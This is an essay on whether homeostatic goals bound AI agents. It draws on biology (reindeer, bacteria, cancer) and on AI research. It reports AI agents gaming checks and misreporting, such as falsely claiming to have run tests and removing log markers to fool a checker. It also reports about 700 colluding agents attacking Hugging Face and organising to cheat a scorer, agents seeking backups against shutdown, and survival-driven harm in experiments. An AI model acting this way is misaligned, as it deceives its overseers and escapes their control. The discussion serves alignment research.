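Pihlakas's agent isn't a satisficer in Armstrong's sense. If the target is 100 paperclips, a squared-deviation formula penalises the 101st, so an agent that follows it wouldn't turn itself into one that wants as many paperclips as possible. But the agent may already be maximising its expected score, and Armstrong's argument gives no reason to expect it to be less thorough.

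Armstrong's later *Agents that don’t become maximisers* describes an agent that generally doesn't turn into a maximiser. The agent wants to keep its expected utility, a measure of how good it expects the result to be, within a range such as 4 to 6. Maximising would usually overshoot that range, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. A satisficer, by contrast, has only a minimum, so maximising is always acceptable to it.

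In his example, such an agent aims for an average utility between 4 and 6. It has three actions, with utilities of 0, 5 and 10, but one will be removed at random before it chooses. If it always took the higher of the remaining two, it would get 5, 10 or 10, an average of about 8.3. Always taking the lower one would average about 1.7. Choosing at random averages exactly 5, which is within the range. No fixed ranking of the three actions gives an average between 4 and 6, so this agent isn't a maximiser of any kind.

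Keeping an agent's expected utility within a range has a serious flaw as a safety measure, because it doesn't rule out drastic action. An agent that aims for an expected utility between 0.8 and 1 could choose an extreme plan that achieves 1, follow it with a probability of 90%, and otherwise do nothing useful. Its expected utility would be 0.9, which is within the range. According to a reply in the discussion of the post, such an agent is also unstable and would usually rewrite itself into something else, though not necessarily a maximiser.

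### A lazy agent and its tireless copy

A reader of *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* raised a similar problem for agents that limit their effort. Suppose an AI's goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and it is "lazy", meaning that every thought and action carries a small penalty. Building a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty would be too much work. But the AI could rent a server, copy its code and trained model onto it, and delete the part of the copied code that makes it lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to make the paperclips more secure. The reader compares this to someone in debt who takes medication because they can't concentrate on a desk job.

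Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent, it is already 99% sure of succeeding, and each action carries a penalty of 0.000001. Building a fortress with a million actions would bring a penalty of 1 and a gain of at most 0.01, so the agent doesn't build one. Making the copy takes only 100 actions, for a penalty of 0.0001. The objection works if the copy's actions don't count against the original agent, because the agent then gains almost 0.01 even after the penalty.

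If the copy's million actions count, the total penalty is slightly more than 1 and the agent has no reason to make the copy. So the laziness holds if it applies to all the work that results from the agent's decision, but not if it applies only to the agent's own work.

A tired lion can't get around its tiredness by making a tireless lion to hunt for it, and its cubs will get tired too.

Pihlakas accepts that this is plausible, and adds that people might themselves build a powerful optimiser out of laziness. But he disputes several of the reader's assumptions.

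His first reply is that making a copy isn't free. This is true, but like a sponsor's other bills, the expense restrains the agent only if it is factored into the agent's goal.

Pihlakas also argues that a powerful agent should have more than one objective. A copy would have to respect the original's other objectives, and diminishing returns would give it a reason to stop strengthening the walls and do something else. This is a good reply when strengthening the walls would interfere with another objective. If one of the agent's targets is to keep a nearby field undisturbed, a copy with the same targets has a reason not to build a fortress on it.

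The argument from diminishing returns is less convincing where the objectives don't interfere with one another. The reader had already pointed out that the original could eat lunch while its copy built the fortress. Diminishing returns would limit the building only if the copy had a more valuable task to do instead.

Pihlakas's strongest reply is that the main agent is responsible for whatever its sub-agent does. He says people would hold the main agent accountable, and that the law shouldn't allow anyone to create sub-agents that run out of control. If the main agent's goal includes this responsibility, the sub-agent's effort and any damage it causes count against the main agent, as the calculation requires. If the responsibility exists only in law, it will restrain the main agent only as far as that agent expects someone to detect the sub-agent and enforce the rule.

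Even a built-in rule would need a careful definition of a sub-agent. If the rule covers only copies, the agent could still write an ordinary program to do the work, hire a contractor or persuade a colleague. A rule that covers every consequence of the agent's actions covers these cases too, but it requires the agent to predict those consequences. The agent might then avoid useful delegation because it can't be sure how much work someone else will do.

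### What rational agents do with their own goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves several results about when an agent will change its own goals. At each step in the model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function is a formula that scores how well things are going, from 0 to 1. The agent can make any change at any time, which is more freedom than a real system would have.

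The result depends on how the agent evaluates its future:

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | Changes its utility function to one that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, but without considering how a change would affect its later actions | May change or not, and could damage itself by accident |
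| Realistic | By its current utility function, taking into account how a change would affect its later actions | Makes only changes that do no harm by that function |

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent uses the command because it will then get maximum utility whether it wins or loses. A realistic agent predicts that it would have no reason to play well after the change. It still cares about winning, so it leaves its utility function alone.

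The proof for the realistic agent is fairly short. Suppose the agent considers switching to a policy that would act worse, by its current utility function, after some possible observation. It assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability, so switching would lower its expected utility. An agent that chooses the best available option therefore won't switch. Hibbard had proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues showed that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless changes.

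A realistic agent judges changes to itself entirely by its current utility function. If its target is 100 paperclips, it will want its future self to have the same target, because a version that wanted more would score badly by the current one. But if its restraint comes from a slow planning program or a spending limit that the utility function doesn't mention, the agent may regard the restraint as a fault and remove it. Laziness is safe from removal only if the utility function penalises effort, including effort by the agent's copies.

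Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this stability also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a realistic agent evaluates any new target by its current one.

Their theorem also doesn't cover tampering with a utility function's inputs. The chess agent might keep its goal but alter the chess program to report a win. Metoyer's button works this way, since it changes the needs used in the reward formula but not the formula itself.

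Real agents make mistakes, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that even small ones can matter a great deal. They considered an agent whose choice is always within some small amount ε of the best possible total score. This is much like a satisficer with very high standards. If it can modify itself, the future value it may have lost by step t is at most:

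min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the most an agent can ever gain, so an agent whose loss reaches it loses everything it could have gained. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, that maximum is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and 10 by step 67.

Discounting causes this growth. A loss of 10 that begins 66 steps from now has a present value of about 0.0096, which is below 0.01. The agent can therefore accept a change that will make it useless after 66 steps and still count as almost perfect today. An agent that can't modify itself and stays within 0.01 of the best score in every situation doesn't have this problem.

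A short horizon makes the deterioration faster. With γ at 0.5, an agent can gain at most 2, and it could lose all of that by the ninth step. A designer who lowers γ to make an agent less likely to hoard may therefore also make it give less weight to what it will become.

Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount factors. For example, if an agent's utility function is never off by more than 0.01 and its discount factor γ is 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 in utility, however long it runs. The agent keeps making the best choices by its slightly mistaken standards, so it has no reason to make those standards worse.

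These are worst cases, and most agents of this kind might do much better. The model also leaves out people who could notice the deterioration and repair the agent. But it shows that the realistic agent's stability depends on choosing almost perfectly, and no one can assume that an agent built to accept "good enough" will do that.

### AI systems that help modify AI systems

A language-model agent usually can't change its weights while it works, but it may be able to edit the software around them, including its instructions, tools and stored notes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrote its own software. The researchers' program tested each new version, and the better ones became starting points for more changes. The share of problems the agent solved on one programming test rose from 20% to 50%, although its language model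 stayed the same.

Other systems have helped to train themselves or later models. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write study notes on a passage, then used the notes to update its weights. When the model answered questions about the passage without seeing it again, its accuracy rose from about 33% to 47%. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write and improve programs, had found a way to shorten Gemini's training time by about 1%. Leading developers also use language models to write much of the code for building later models.

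In these three examples, people chose the measure of success, whereas Everitt's realistic agent approves each change by its own current goal. A version of a coding agent that stops to ask permission may solve fewer problems in an hour than one that doesn't. If a program keeps whichever version scores higher, the habit of asking could disappear even if no agent had the goal of removing it. People who anticipated this could prevent it by including the habit in the score.

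Agents sometimes interfere with the score as well. Zhang and Hu's agents tended to claim they had run tests when they hadn't. The researchers asked the system to fix this and measured its progress by looking for certain markers in the agents' logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. It still made the false claims, but the checker could no longer detect them.

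Metoyer cites two related findings. Africa and Ting (2025) had language models grade their own work, and the models gave themselves higher grades when the grades determined their reward. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks with easily exploited scoring, and some went on to tamper with their own reward. Neither experiment used a homeostatic reward, so it remains untested whether a cap like Metoyer's would make language models less likely to do this.

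## Copying: bounded individuals and growing lineages

An agent that never alters its goals can still affect much of the world if it multiplies. Homeostasis keeps conditions inside one body within certain ranges, but doesn't limit the number of bodies. A reindeer stops grazing when it is full, but a herd that has doubled eats about twice as much.

### Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* keeps its internal acidity nearly constant when the acidity of its surroundings changes, and it keeps its size within a range by dividing. Researchers who filmed growing cells in the 2010s found that each one adds roughly the same volume between divisions, whatever its size at birth. If that volume is 1 unit, a newborn cell of 1.4 units grows to 2.4 and splits into two cells of 1.2. Their daughters start at 1.1, and later generations start closer to 1. The same cycle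 of growth and division that returns cells to their normal size therefore also makes the lineage grow.

In good conditions, a cell can divide every 20 minutes. That allows 72 doublings in 24 hours, so a single cell could become:

2⁷² ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹ cells

At one picogram (a trillionth of a gram) each, they would weigh about 4,700 tonnes. After about 44 hours, they would outweigh the Earth.

In nature, food runs out long before then. Waste also accumulates, and viruses, predators and immune systems kill many of the cells. In a laboratory flask, growth usually stops at a few billion cells per millilitre. Many bacteria can detect how crowded they are, but they mostly use this to time joint activities, such as releasing toxins, rather than to limit their numbers.

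Slow breeders can multiply in the same way, because a lineage grows whenever its members leave, on average, more than one surviving descendant each. At 1.1 descendants each, one individual has nearly 14,000 living descendants after 100 generations.

### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In 1944, the US Coast Guard released 29 yearling reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea as emergency food for men stationed there. The men soon left, and the island had no wolves. *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, by Miller, Barry and Calvert, gives the biologist David Klein's later counts.

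| Year | Reindeer | Average growth per year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | – |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 34% |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 28% |
| 1966 | 42 | – |

By 1963, there were 47 reindeer per square mile, and they were grazing the lichens heavily. According to the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute, Klein noticed that the animals had become smaller and that there were fewer yearlings per adult. When he returned in 1966, he found skeletons all over the island and no fawns. Of the 42 survivors, 41 were female, and the only male had abnormal antlers and probably couldn't breed. The herd died out over the next decade or so.

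The reindeer were smaller in 1963 than in 1957, so the damage to the lichens probably didn't come from each animal eating more. The herd had grown 207-fold in 19 years, and nearly all of its extra demand for food came from the number of animals. The herd's slower growth after 1957 suggests that crowding had begun to affect the reindeer. But the herd could keep growing for years by eating lichens that would take decades to grow back.

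Researchers disagree about what caused the crash. Klein concluded in 1968 that the food supply, together with the climate, had controlled the population. Miller and colleagues reply that the herd wasn't about to collapse in 1963, and that severe weather can kill a large part of a population even when there is enough food in total. The Geophysical Institute reports that Klein later suspected an extreme winter had made an already weakened herd collapse. The two causes are hard to separate because there was only one herd and no count between 1963 and 1966. The growth before the crash is much clearer, and that growth shows how little each animal's satiety restrained the herd.

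The same thing can happen with predators that rest after a kill. Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska* describes an island with many deer where biologists released two pairs of wolves in 1960. Within four years there were 13 wolves, and the deer had declined sharply. By 1968, one wolf remained, and deer survived only in a few areas of rough ground and dense cover. Even if each wolf had stopped eating whenever it was full, the pack would still have eaten most of the deer.

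### Whether populations limit themselves

The British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards thought that most animal populations have something like a set point. In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), he argued that animals breed less when crowded, so that they don't exhaust their food. He thought gatherings such as the evening flocks of starlings let animals assess their numbers. He also argued that groups whose members showed restraint survived, while groups that bred as fast as possible ran out of food and died.

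The ornithologist David Lack explained the same restraint by its benefits to the parents. Suppose a pair of birds that lays four eggs raises three chicks, while a pair that lays six raises only two because it can't find enough food for all its chicks. The pair that lays fewer eggs then leaves more descendants, so it needn't be holding back for the good of the group.

The American evolutionary biologist George Williams added in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that restraint for the group's sake would rarely last. If 99% of pairs in a bird population hold back and raise three surviving chicks, while 1% raise four, the unrestrained birds will make up half the population after 16 generations. This assumes that chicks inherit their parents' habit and are otherwise equally likely to survive. The population may then run out of food, but too late for the shortage to favour the birds that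 held back.

Territories are a harder case for Lack and Williams because they do limit some populations. A red grouse without a territory usually doesn't breed. But when researchers remove a territory's owner, another grouse often moves in and breeds, so the birds without territories seem to be losing a competition rather than voluntarily holding back from breeding.

Most biologists came to side with Lack and Williams, although restraint can evolve when groups stay largely separate. In 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew bacteria in small wells with a virus that kills them. When they moved viruses only between neighbouring wells, the viruses that left more bacteria alive did well, because those that killed more soon ran out of bacteria nearby. When they also moved viruses between distant wells, the ones that killed more took over.

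### How a body controls its cells

An animal's body is a lineage of cells, and those cells limit their numbers. A person starts as one cell, and 45 doublings would produce about 35 trillion, roughly the number in an adult. The total then stays fairly steady for decades, even though the body replaces billions of cells every day.

The body regulates its number of red blood cells through a control loop much like the one for hunger. When the blood carries too little oxygen, the kidneys release more of a hormone called erythropoietin, and the bone marrow makes more red cells. As oxygen rises, the hormone falls and production slows. Neither the bacteria nor the reindeer regulate the size of their own populations.

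Several other controls act on individual cells. Most cells need growth signals from elsewhere in the body before they divide. Damaged or unneeded cells destroy themselves, a process called programmed cell death. Proteins called tumour suppressors stop a cell with damaged DNA from dividing, or cause it to die.

Researchers can test one of these controls by removing it. In 1992, Donehower and colleagues bred mice without p53, a major tumour suppressor. Most of the mice developed normally, which shows that other controls can limit cell numbers for a while. But most had tumours by six months of age, so long-term control evidently depends heavily on p53.

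*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as a breakdown of cooperation between cells. In a healthy body, cells restrain their division, die when they should, share out the work, share resources and look after their surroundings. Cancer cells cheat by failing to do some or all of these things. The researchers found cancer or similar growths in every major branch of multicellular life they examined, so the problem isn't limited to animals.

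A cancer cell still regulates its own water, salts and acidity, because it would die otherwise. But the rest of the body no longer controls its division. Some cancers have outlived the bodies they started in. For example, a tumour that spreads between dogs during mating descends from a single dog that lived thousands of years ago.

Healthy cells in a body have an evolutionary reason to cooperate that separate animals lack. The cells carry nearly the same genes, and a liver cell can normally pass on its genes only by helping the body reproduce. Copies of an AI agent can be even more alike than these cells, but that similarity doesn't give them growth signals, programmed death or any way to count how many copies exist.

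### Separate targets and shared targets

Software can multiply faster than reindeer and, given enough hardware, faster than bacteria. A reindeer calf has to grow up before it can breed, but a copy of an AI agent can start work within minutes on any suitable computer, with everything the original had learned.

The combined goal of an agent's copies depends on whether each copy has its own target. Suppose an agent's goal is to have 100 paperclips in a bin, and someone makes 1,000 copies. If each copy has its own bin, their goals add up to 100,000 paperclips. If they all share one bin, the total is still 100.

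Whether total demand grows with the number of copies can depend on how the goal is worded. Copies told to "keep your own battery charged" each have a different battery to charge, so each new copy adds to the demand, whereas copies told to "keep the hospital's main battery charged" all have the same one. Nearly all of an animal's needs are like the first goal. A calf's hunger, for example, is separate from its mother's. An AI agent can have goals like the second, which don't grow as it is copied, and this could make it more bounded than any animal.

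But agents that share a target have to coordinate. Suppose ten copies look into the bin at the same moment and see 60 paperclips. If each one makes the missing 40, the bin ends up with 460. If each then removes the excess 360, they empty it. They can avoid this if one copy makes all 40, or if each makes four.

Sharing can also reduce the reserves that copies need. Suppose 100 copies each hold 10 spare units, or 1,000 in total, because their needs vary from day to day. If those needs vary independently, low needs in some copies will often offset high needs in others, and random variation in the total grows only with the square root of the number of copies. A shared reserve of about 100 units then gives similar protection. The saving disappears if a single event, such as a power cut, affects every copy at once.

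A shared target doesn't limit effort, though. Each copy uses computing power, and if each of 1,000 copies is unsure of the count and installs its own camera, there will be 1,000 cameras monitoring a single bin of paperclips.

### Why a homeostatic agent would copy itself

Animals have a drive to mate because those without one left few descendants. Pihlakas's formula includes no such drive. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips gains nothing from the mere existence of another agent like itself, and a copy with its own bin might compete with it for wire.

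It could still have a use for copies. A copy might pursue one objective while the original pursues another. An agent might also build a copy without the original's restraints, as the previous section described.

Copies can also serve as backups. If each copy has a 10% chance of failing before the job is finished, and the failures are independent, two copies cut the chance of total failure to 1% and three cut it to 0.1%. As with recounts of paperclips, even a small downside to each copy gives the agent a reason to stop after a few, but if copies have no downside, a maximiser always has a reason to make another.

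If one operator can switch off every copy of an agent at once, ten copies protect the agent hardly better than one. An agent that wanted backups against shutdown would therefore have a reason to place copies with other operators, which is much more worrying than running extra copies with the same operator.

People are a more immediate cause of copying than anything the agent wants. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time because people eat chickens and eggs, not because chickens seek to multiply. A company can likewise start 1,000 copies of an agent that would have been content to work alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario in which AI systems do most AI development work, people still set its direction, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 100,000. If agents did that extra work, the company would need a great many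 of them, even if each one had modest goals.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, thinks the danger would come from machines that, like organisms, captured energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, even if they weren't very intelligent. A simple robot that could make its own replacements might spread as zebra mussels have, and cause widespread harm.

A lineage can do damage without any member planning it. Hossaini would restrict machines that take energy directly from their environment and would look for unexplained energy use in computer networks. The restriction suits robots better than software. An agent that copied itself onto rented servers would use electricity that someone else generated and that a customer appeared to be paying for.

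### Selection among copies

If copies differ, some types may become more common than others, whatever the original was like. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argued that this would tend to produce selfish AI systems. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection doesn't require DNA. It requires that things vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some types spread more than others.
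2. AI systems meet these conditions. Developers produce many versions, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly.
3. Companies and armies compete, so they will favour systems that get results quickly and with little supervision.
4. Over time, this competition will favour systems that gain influence, avoid being switched off and deceive people when it pays.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development looks more like breeding domestic animals. People can look ahead when they decide which systems to keep, and they usually want obedient and harmless ones. Dogs were bred partly for being easy to live with, whereas wolves had to compete for food and mates. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would be serious if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

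Their comparison weakens the fourth step of Hendrycks's argument, because competition between companies need not favour the same traits as competition between wild animals. A customer may well prefer an agent that stops when told to. But breeders can also favour traits unintentionally. People who chose Labradors that were easy to train as assistance dogs may have made them hungrier. A company that kept whichever agents finished the most work might similarly end up with agents that were bad at stopping.

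Selection also requires differences, which software can limit more easily than living things can. Every human child has dozens of new mutations, whereas a computer can copy a file exactly and check the copy against the original. A million exact copies of a restrained agent give selection very little to act on, although the copies may still come to behave differently through their instructions, stored notes or further training. Most of the differences arise when developers produce a new model, and developers largely control selection at that point.

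When AI agents copy themselves unsupervised, how common each version becomes depends on how many working copies it produces. Suppose one version copies itself only when it has a task to share, and another does so whenever it finds a free server. The second version will become more common even if both have the same target for paperclips. Giving each agent a homeostatic goal doesn't prevent this, just as keeping its acidity stable doesn't prevent a bacterium from dividing.

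### Large numbers of agents today

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish figures on their development work, covering how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how each company divides its computing power. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August.

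A monitoring program checks every action by these agents before it takes effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Although that rate is very low, it amounts to more than 21,000 blocked decisions. The system also flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them. The rate doesn't measure how often the agents misbehave, because some blocked decisions may be harmless and some dangerous ones may have got through. But if the rate stayed the same, running ten times as many agents would lead to ten times as many blocked decisions.

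Large numbers matter more when agents cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems when many of them began to work together, and some attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what they had done. The investigators found about 1,200 separate agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. One of the investigators, Cotra (2026), says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had previously thought one agent might have created several helpers.

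OpenAI had started all the agents, so the group didn't grow through an agent copying itself. One of the agents set up a message board that the others could use. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, writes in a summary that more than 50 agents had posted on it within a few hours. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that they eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

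Each agent had its own task with a definite end, but the group put much of its work into joint projects, mostly to get cheating past the automatic scorer. Some agents gave up their own chance of success by ending their runs early to collect information for the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning, "We should obey collective", and reports that the agent first tried to delay and then agreed to an experiment that would make it fail.

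This looks a little like a body cell that dies for the good of the body. Most of the activity came from a single internal model, with GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for roughly 5%, so many of the agents were very alike. The investigation didn't compare them with a mixed group of models, so it doesn't show whether they cooperated because they were alike. They also had similar tasks and a common way to communicate, which could explain the cooperation, since people who share a problem also cooperate.

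Limits on individual agents did not limit the group as a whole. The agent that set up the board later handed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then organised a good deal of the research into cheating. An agent's budget stops limiting its work once it hands that work to another agent. Agents can also combine their budgets, so 1,200 agents with $10 each can spend $12,000 on one project.

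The numbers are more reliable than the explanations of why the agents acted as they did. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts covering one week, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had been involved in the incident. Mother Jones quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if it had lied. The agents also weren't homeostatic, so the case doesn't show how agents with Pihlakas's goals would behave in such a group.

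### Computing power and operators as limits

AI agents can't multiply like bacteria because every copy needs a computer, and today this is a strong limit. At a dollar an hour each, which is cheap for a capable system, 30,000 agents would cost about $263 million a year. An agent also needs access to its own weights to copy itself, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their leading models. The agents' operators decide how many to run and can switch them off.

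A copy of an AI agent does nothing until a computer runs it. In this respect, an AI agent is more like a virus, which is inert outside a living cell, than a bacterium, which can start dividing by itself when it lands on food.

But a shortage of computing power restrains agents much as a shortage of lichen restrained the reindeer. It stops growth only when nearly all the computing power is in use, and by then other people who need it may have to go without. The limit also rises as companies build more data centres and as agents become cheaper to run. If the cost of running an agent halved every year, the money that pays for 30,000 agents today would pay for 240,000 in three years.

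Operators can limit the number of agents long before they run out of resources. But they run agents to get work done, so they have a reason to add another whenever its work is worth more than it costs. They have just as much reason to do this when each agent would be satisfied with very little.

Releasing a model's weights publicly removes some of the operators' control. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and the developer can't switch it off. The number of copies depends on what thousands of separate operators decide, and none of them needs to know how many the others are running.

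## Building artificial versions of the missing limits

An AI agent has no stomach, doesn't age and can run in thousands of copies. The strongest defence of comparing it with organisms is that these differences don't matter if engineers can build in the limits it lacks.

Most of the limits have an obvious substitute. A cap on computation can replace limited metabolic energy, and a fixed end time can replace death. Training can make an agent consider only near-term outcomes, as most animals seem to do. A designer can replace satiety with a rule for choosing actions that reach a target instead of maximizing a quantity.

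The effect of an artificial limit depends heavily on whether the agent can influence it. Suppose an agent costs a dollar an hour to run and has $10. If it can't get more, it stops after ten hours. If it can earn more, each extra dollar buys another hour, so the limit gives it a reason to look for money. Several research groups have tested agents that have to earn their survival.

### Simulated agents that can starve

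Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents running on eight different language models into a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares with food scattered over it. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 from a piece of food. An agent that ran out of energy died. It could share energy with a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

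In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Killing the other agent could provide enough energy to sit still for at most 20 more steps. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials.

All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model, so GPT-4o's 83% would be five attacks. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and one Gemini model stopped attacking, but the other Gemini model did not change. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's drop may mean that its earlier attacks came from a real survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model writes whatever fits the kind of story it seems to be in.

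Another test put survival in conflict with completing a task. The researchers told agents to fetch some treasure within 20 steps. With a safe path, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed poison, compliance fell to 33% for four models, but three others still complied every time. The instructions warned that an agent stepping on the poison would "die soon", so the test can't show whether agents turned back to stay alive or because they had concluded that they would never reach the treasure.

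When food was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had ample energy and the population had reached its cap of 60. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, although they had the same metabolism and just as much food. The metabolism therefore can't explain the first group's restraint.

It didn't limit the number of agents either. An agent needed three pieces of food to produce one offspring, and in an experiment without the cap, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. The effective limit on growth was the researchers' budget. They ran that experiment with only one inexpensive model because they had to pay for every agent's use of it, and unlimited growth would have cost too much.

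### Six agents with bills to pay

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) moved the idea out of simulation by running six language-model agents on the internet for about twelve weeks. The agents had long-term memories, tools and online accounts, but no assigned task. Each began with $600, and every use of its language model reduced the balance. An agent that ran out of money would count as dead.

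None of the agents earned enough to keep running. From 9 May the researchers gave each agent $15 a day, so the experiment no longer tested whether agents could support themselves. In June, one agent sold a book of its essays for $5, the first money any of them had earned without help.

The budget did lead to some economising. Masumori and colleagues report that the agents saved, waited and changed strategy. The number of messages also fell after the daily allowance began, as one would expect from a cap. But the researchers changed several parts of the system during those weeks and don't claim that any one change caused the fall.

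The agents also took steps to protect themselves, designing a way to confirm one another's identity and a plan for restoring an agent from an encrypted copy if its host computer failed. The researchers saw no attempt to seize resources, cause escalating harm or escape containment. This is mildly reassuring, since it shows an agent with a stake in its own survival doesn't always do these things. But people were monitoring the agents and could stop any of them, and the allowance had removed much of the pressure.

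The experiment can't show that the budget produced the interest in survival. The researchers deleted the software's original instruction not to pursue self-preservation or gather resources, and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". That description alone could have led a language model to write about staying alive.

### A mortal agent that asks for protection

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built a simulated agent whose health could decline permanently. It learned how different ways of speaking affected a partner's willingness to protect it, then chose its words based on how the partner's response would affect its remaining life. In a comparison condition, the researchers reset the agent's body. Its words still influenced the partner but no longer changed how long the agent could expect to last.

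Chen and Chen designed the agent to value its remaining life and used a controlled partner, so the result doesn't show that mortality would make other agents behave this way. It does show that such an agent, when it depends on a partner, can learn to get that partner to look after it. The proposal for mortal, caring agents relied on dependence to make an agent look after its partners instead.

### What an elimination rule does

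*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested a threat of removal much like one a business might use. Language models acted as investors in internet memes. In each round, a model read about a real event, chose a meme and an online community to post it in, and earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or called for violence. The instructions warned that a moderator might remove such posts.

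In the pressure condition, each model had to reach 50,000 karma or leave the simulation. The instructions also described a run of losses as the model's fault. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by 7 to 26 percentage points, with an average increase of 14.8 points.

The researchers then varied the parts of this pressure separately, using three models and the same 33 events each time, for 1,089 decisions altogether.

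| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful choices (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for as much karma as possible | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Add threatening language | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Double the target, with no elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Add the elimination rule, in calm language | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |
| Make the wording aggressive as well | +2.0 | −7.1 to +11.1 |

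Only the elimination rule had a clear effect, and the interval for that effect comes close to zero. Still, adding this rule also produced the largest increase in an earlier version of the test.

A model doesn't need its own survival at stake to choose harmful memes. In another of the paper's experiments, models advised a client who was under the same pressure, and they recommended harmful memes 9 points more often, on average, than they had chosen them for themselves. This counts against the idea that the models were protecting themselves. They may instead treat elimination as a sign that the target matters more than anything else.

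Harmful memes were a poor way to survive, because the best harmful option in each event was worth on average about half as much karma as the best harmless one. The models had no information about the karma values and seem to have assumed that shocking posts do well.

Removing posts did not obviously discourage the models either. In a tournament, they chose a harmful meme 63% of the time after a removal and 35% of the time otherwise. But the models that post the most harmful memes also have the most posts removed, so the rounds after a removal come disproportionately from them. This weakens Sakib and colleagues' conclusion that punishment fails. A better test raised the stated chance of removal from 30% to 50%, and harmful choices still didn't fall.

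Unlike a fixed end time, elimination was something the agent could avoid by doing well. If the simulation had ended after a set number of rounds whatever the score, a harmful post couldn't have given the agent more time. None of these four experiments compared the two kinds of ending, so a developer who wants a deadline to restrain an agent without putting it under threat has good theoretical grounds for choosing a fixed end but little experimental evidence.

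### Aiming for a total

A designer can also leave survival out and change how the agent chooses. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops "aspiration-based" agents, which have a target for some total, such as the number of paperclips they make. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a post from the project, describes the simplest version, in which the agent tries to make the *expected* total equal the target. This differs from satisficing because an average above the target is as much of a failure as one below it.

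The method works as follows:

1. For every available action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest average totals it could still obtain afterwards.
2. If the target lies within that range for some action, the agent can take the action. Otherwise, it picks one action that falls short and one that overshoots, and chooses between them at random with probabilities that make the average right.
3. After seeing what happened, it moves its target to the same relative position in the new range, and repeats the process.

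Suppose the target is 100 paperclips and the agent has a machine that works three days out of four. When the machine works, a short run makes 120 paperclips and a long run makes 240. When it doesn't, the agent gets none. Always choosing the short run would give an average of 90, and always choosing the long run would give 180. The target of 100 is one ninth of the way from 90 to 180.

If the machine works, the agent moves its target to 133⅓, which is one ninth of the way from 120 to 240. It meets this target on average by choosing the long run with probability 1/9. If the machine fails, the target drops to zero and the agent stops. The overall average is ¾ × 133⅓ = 100, as required.

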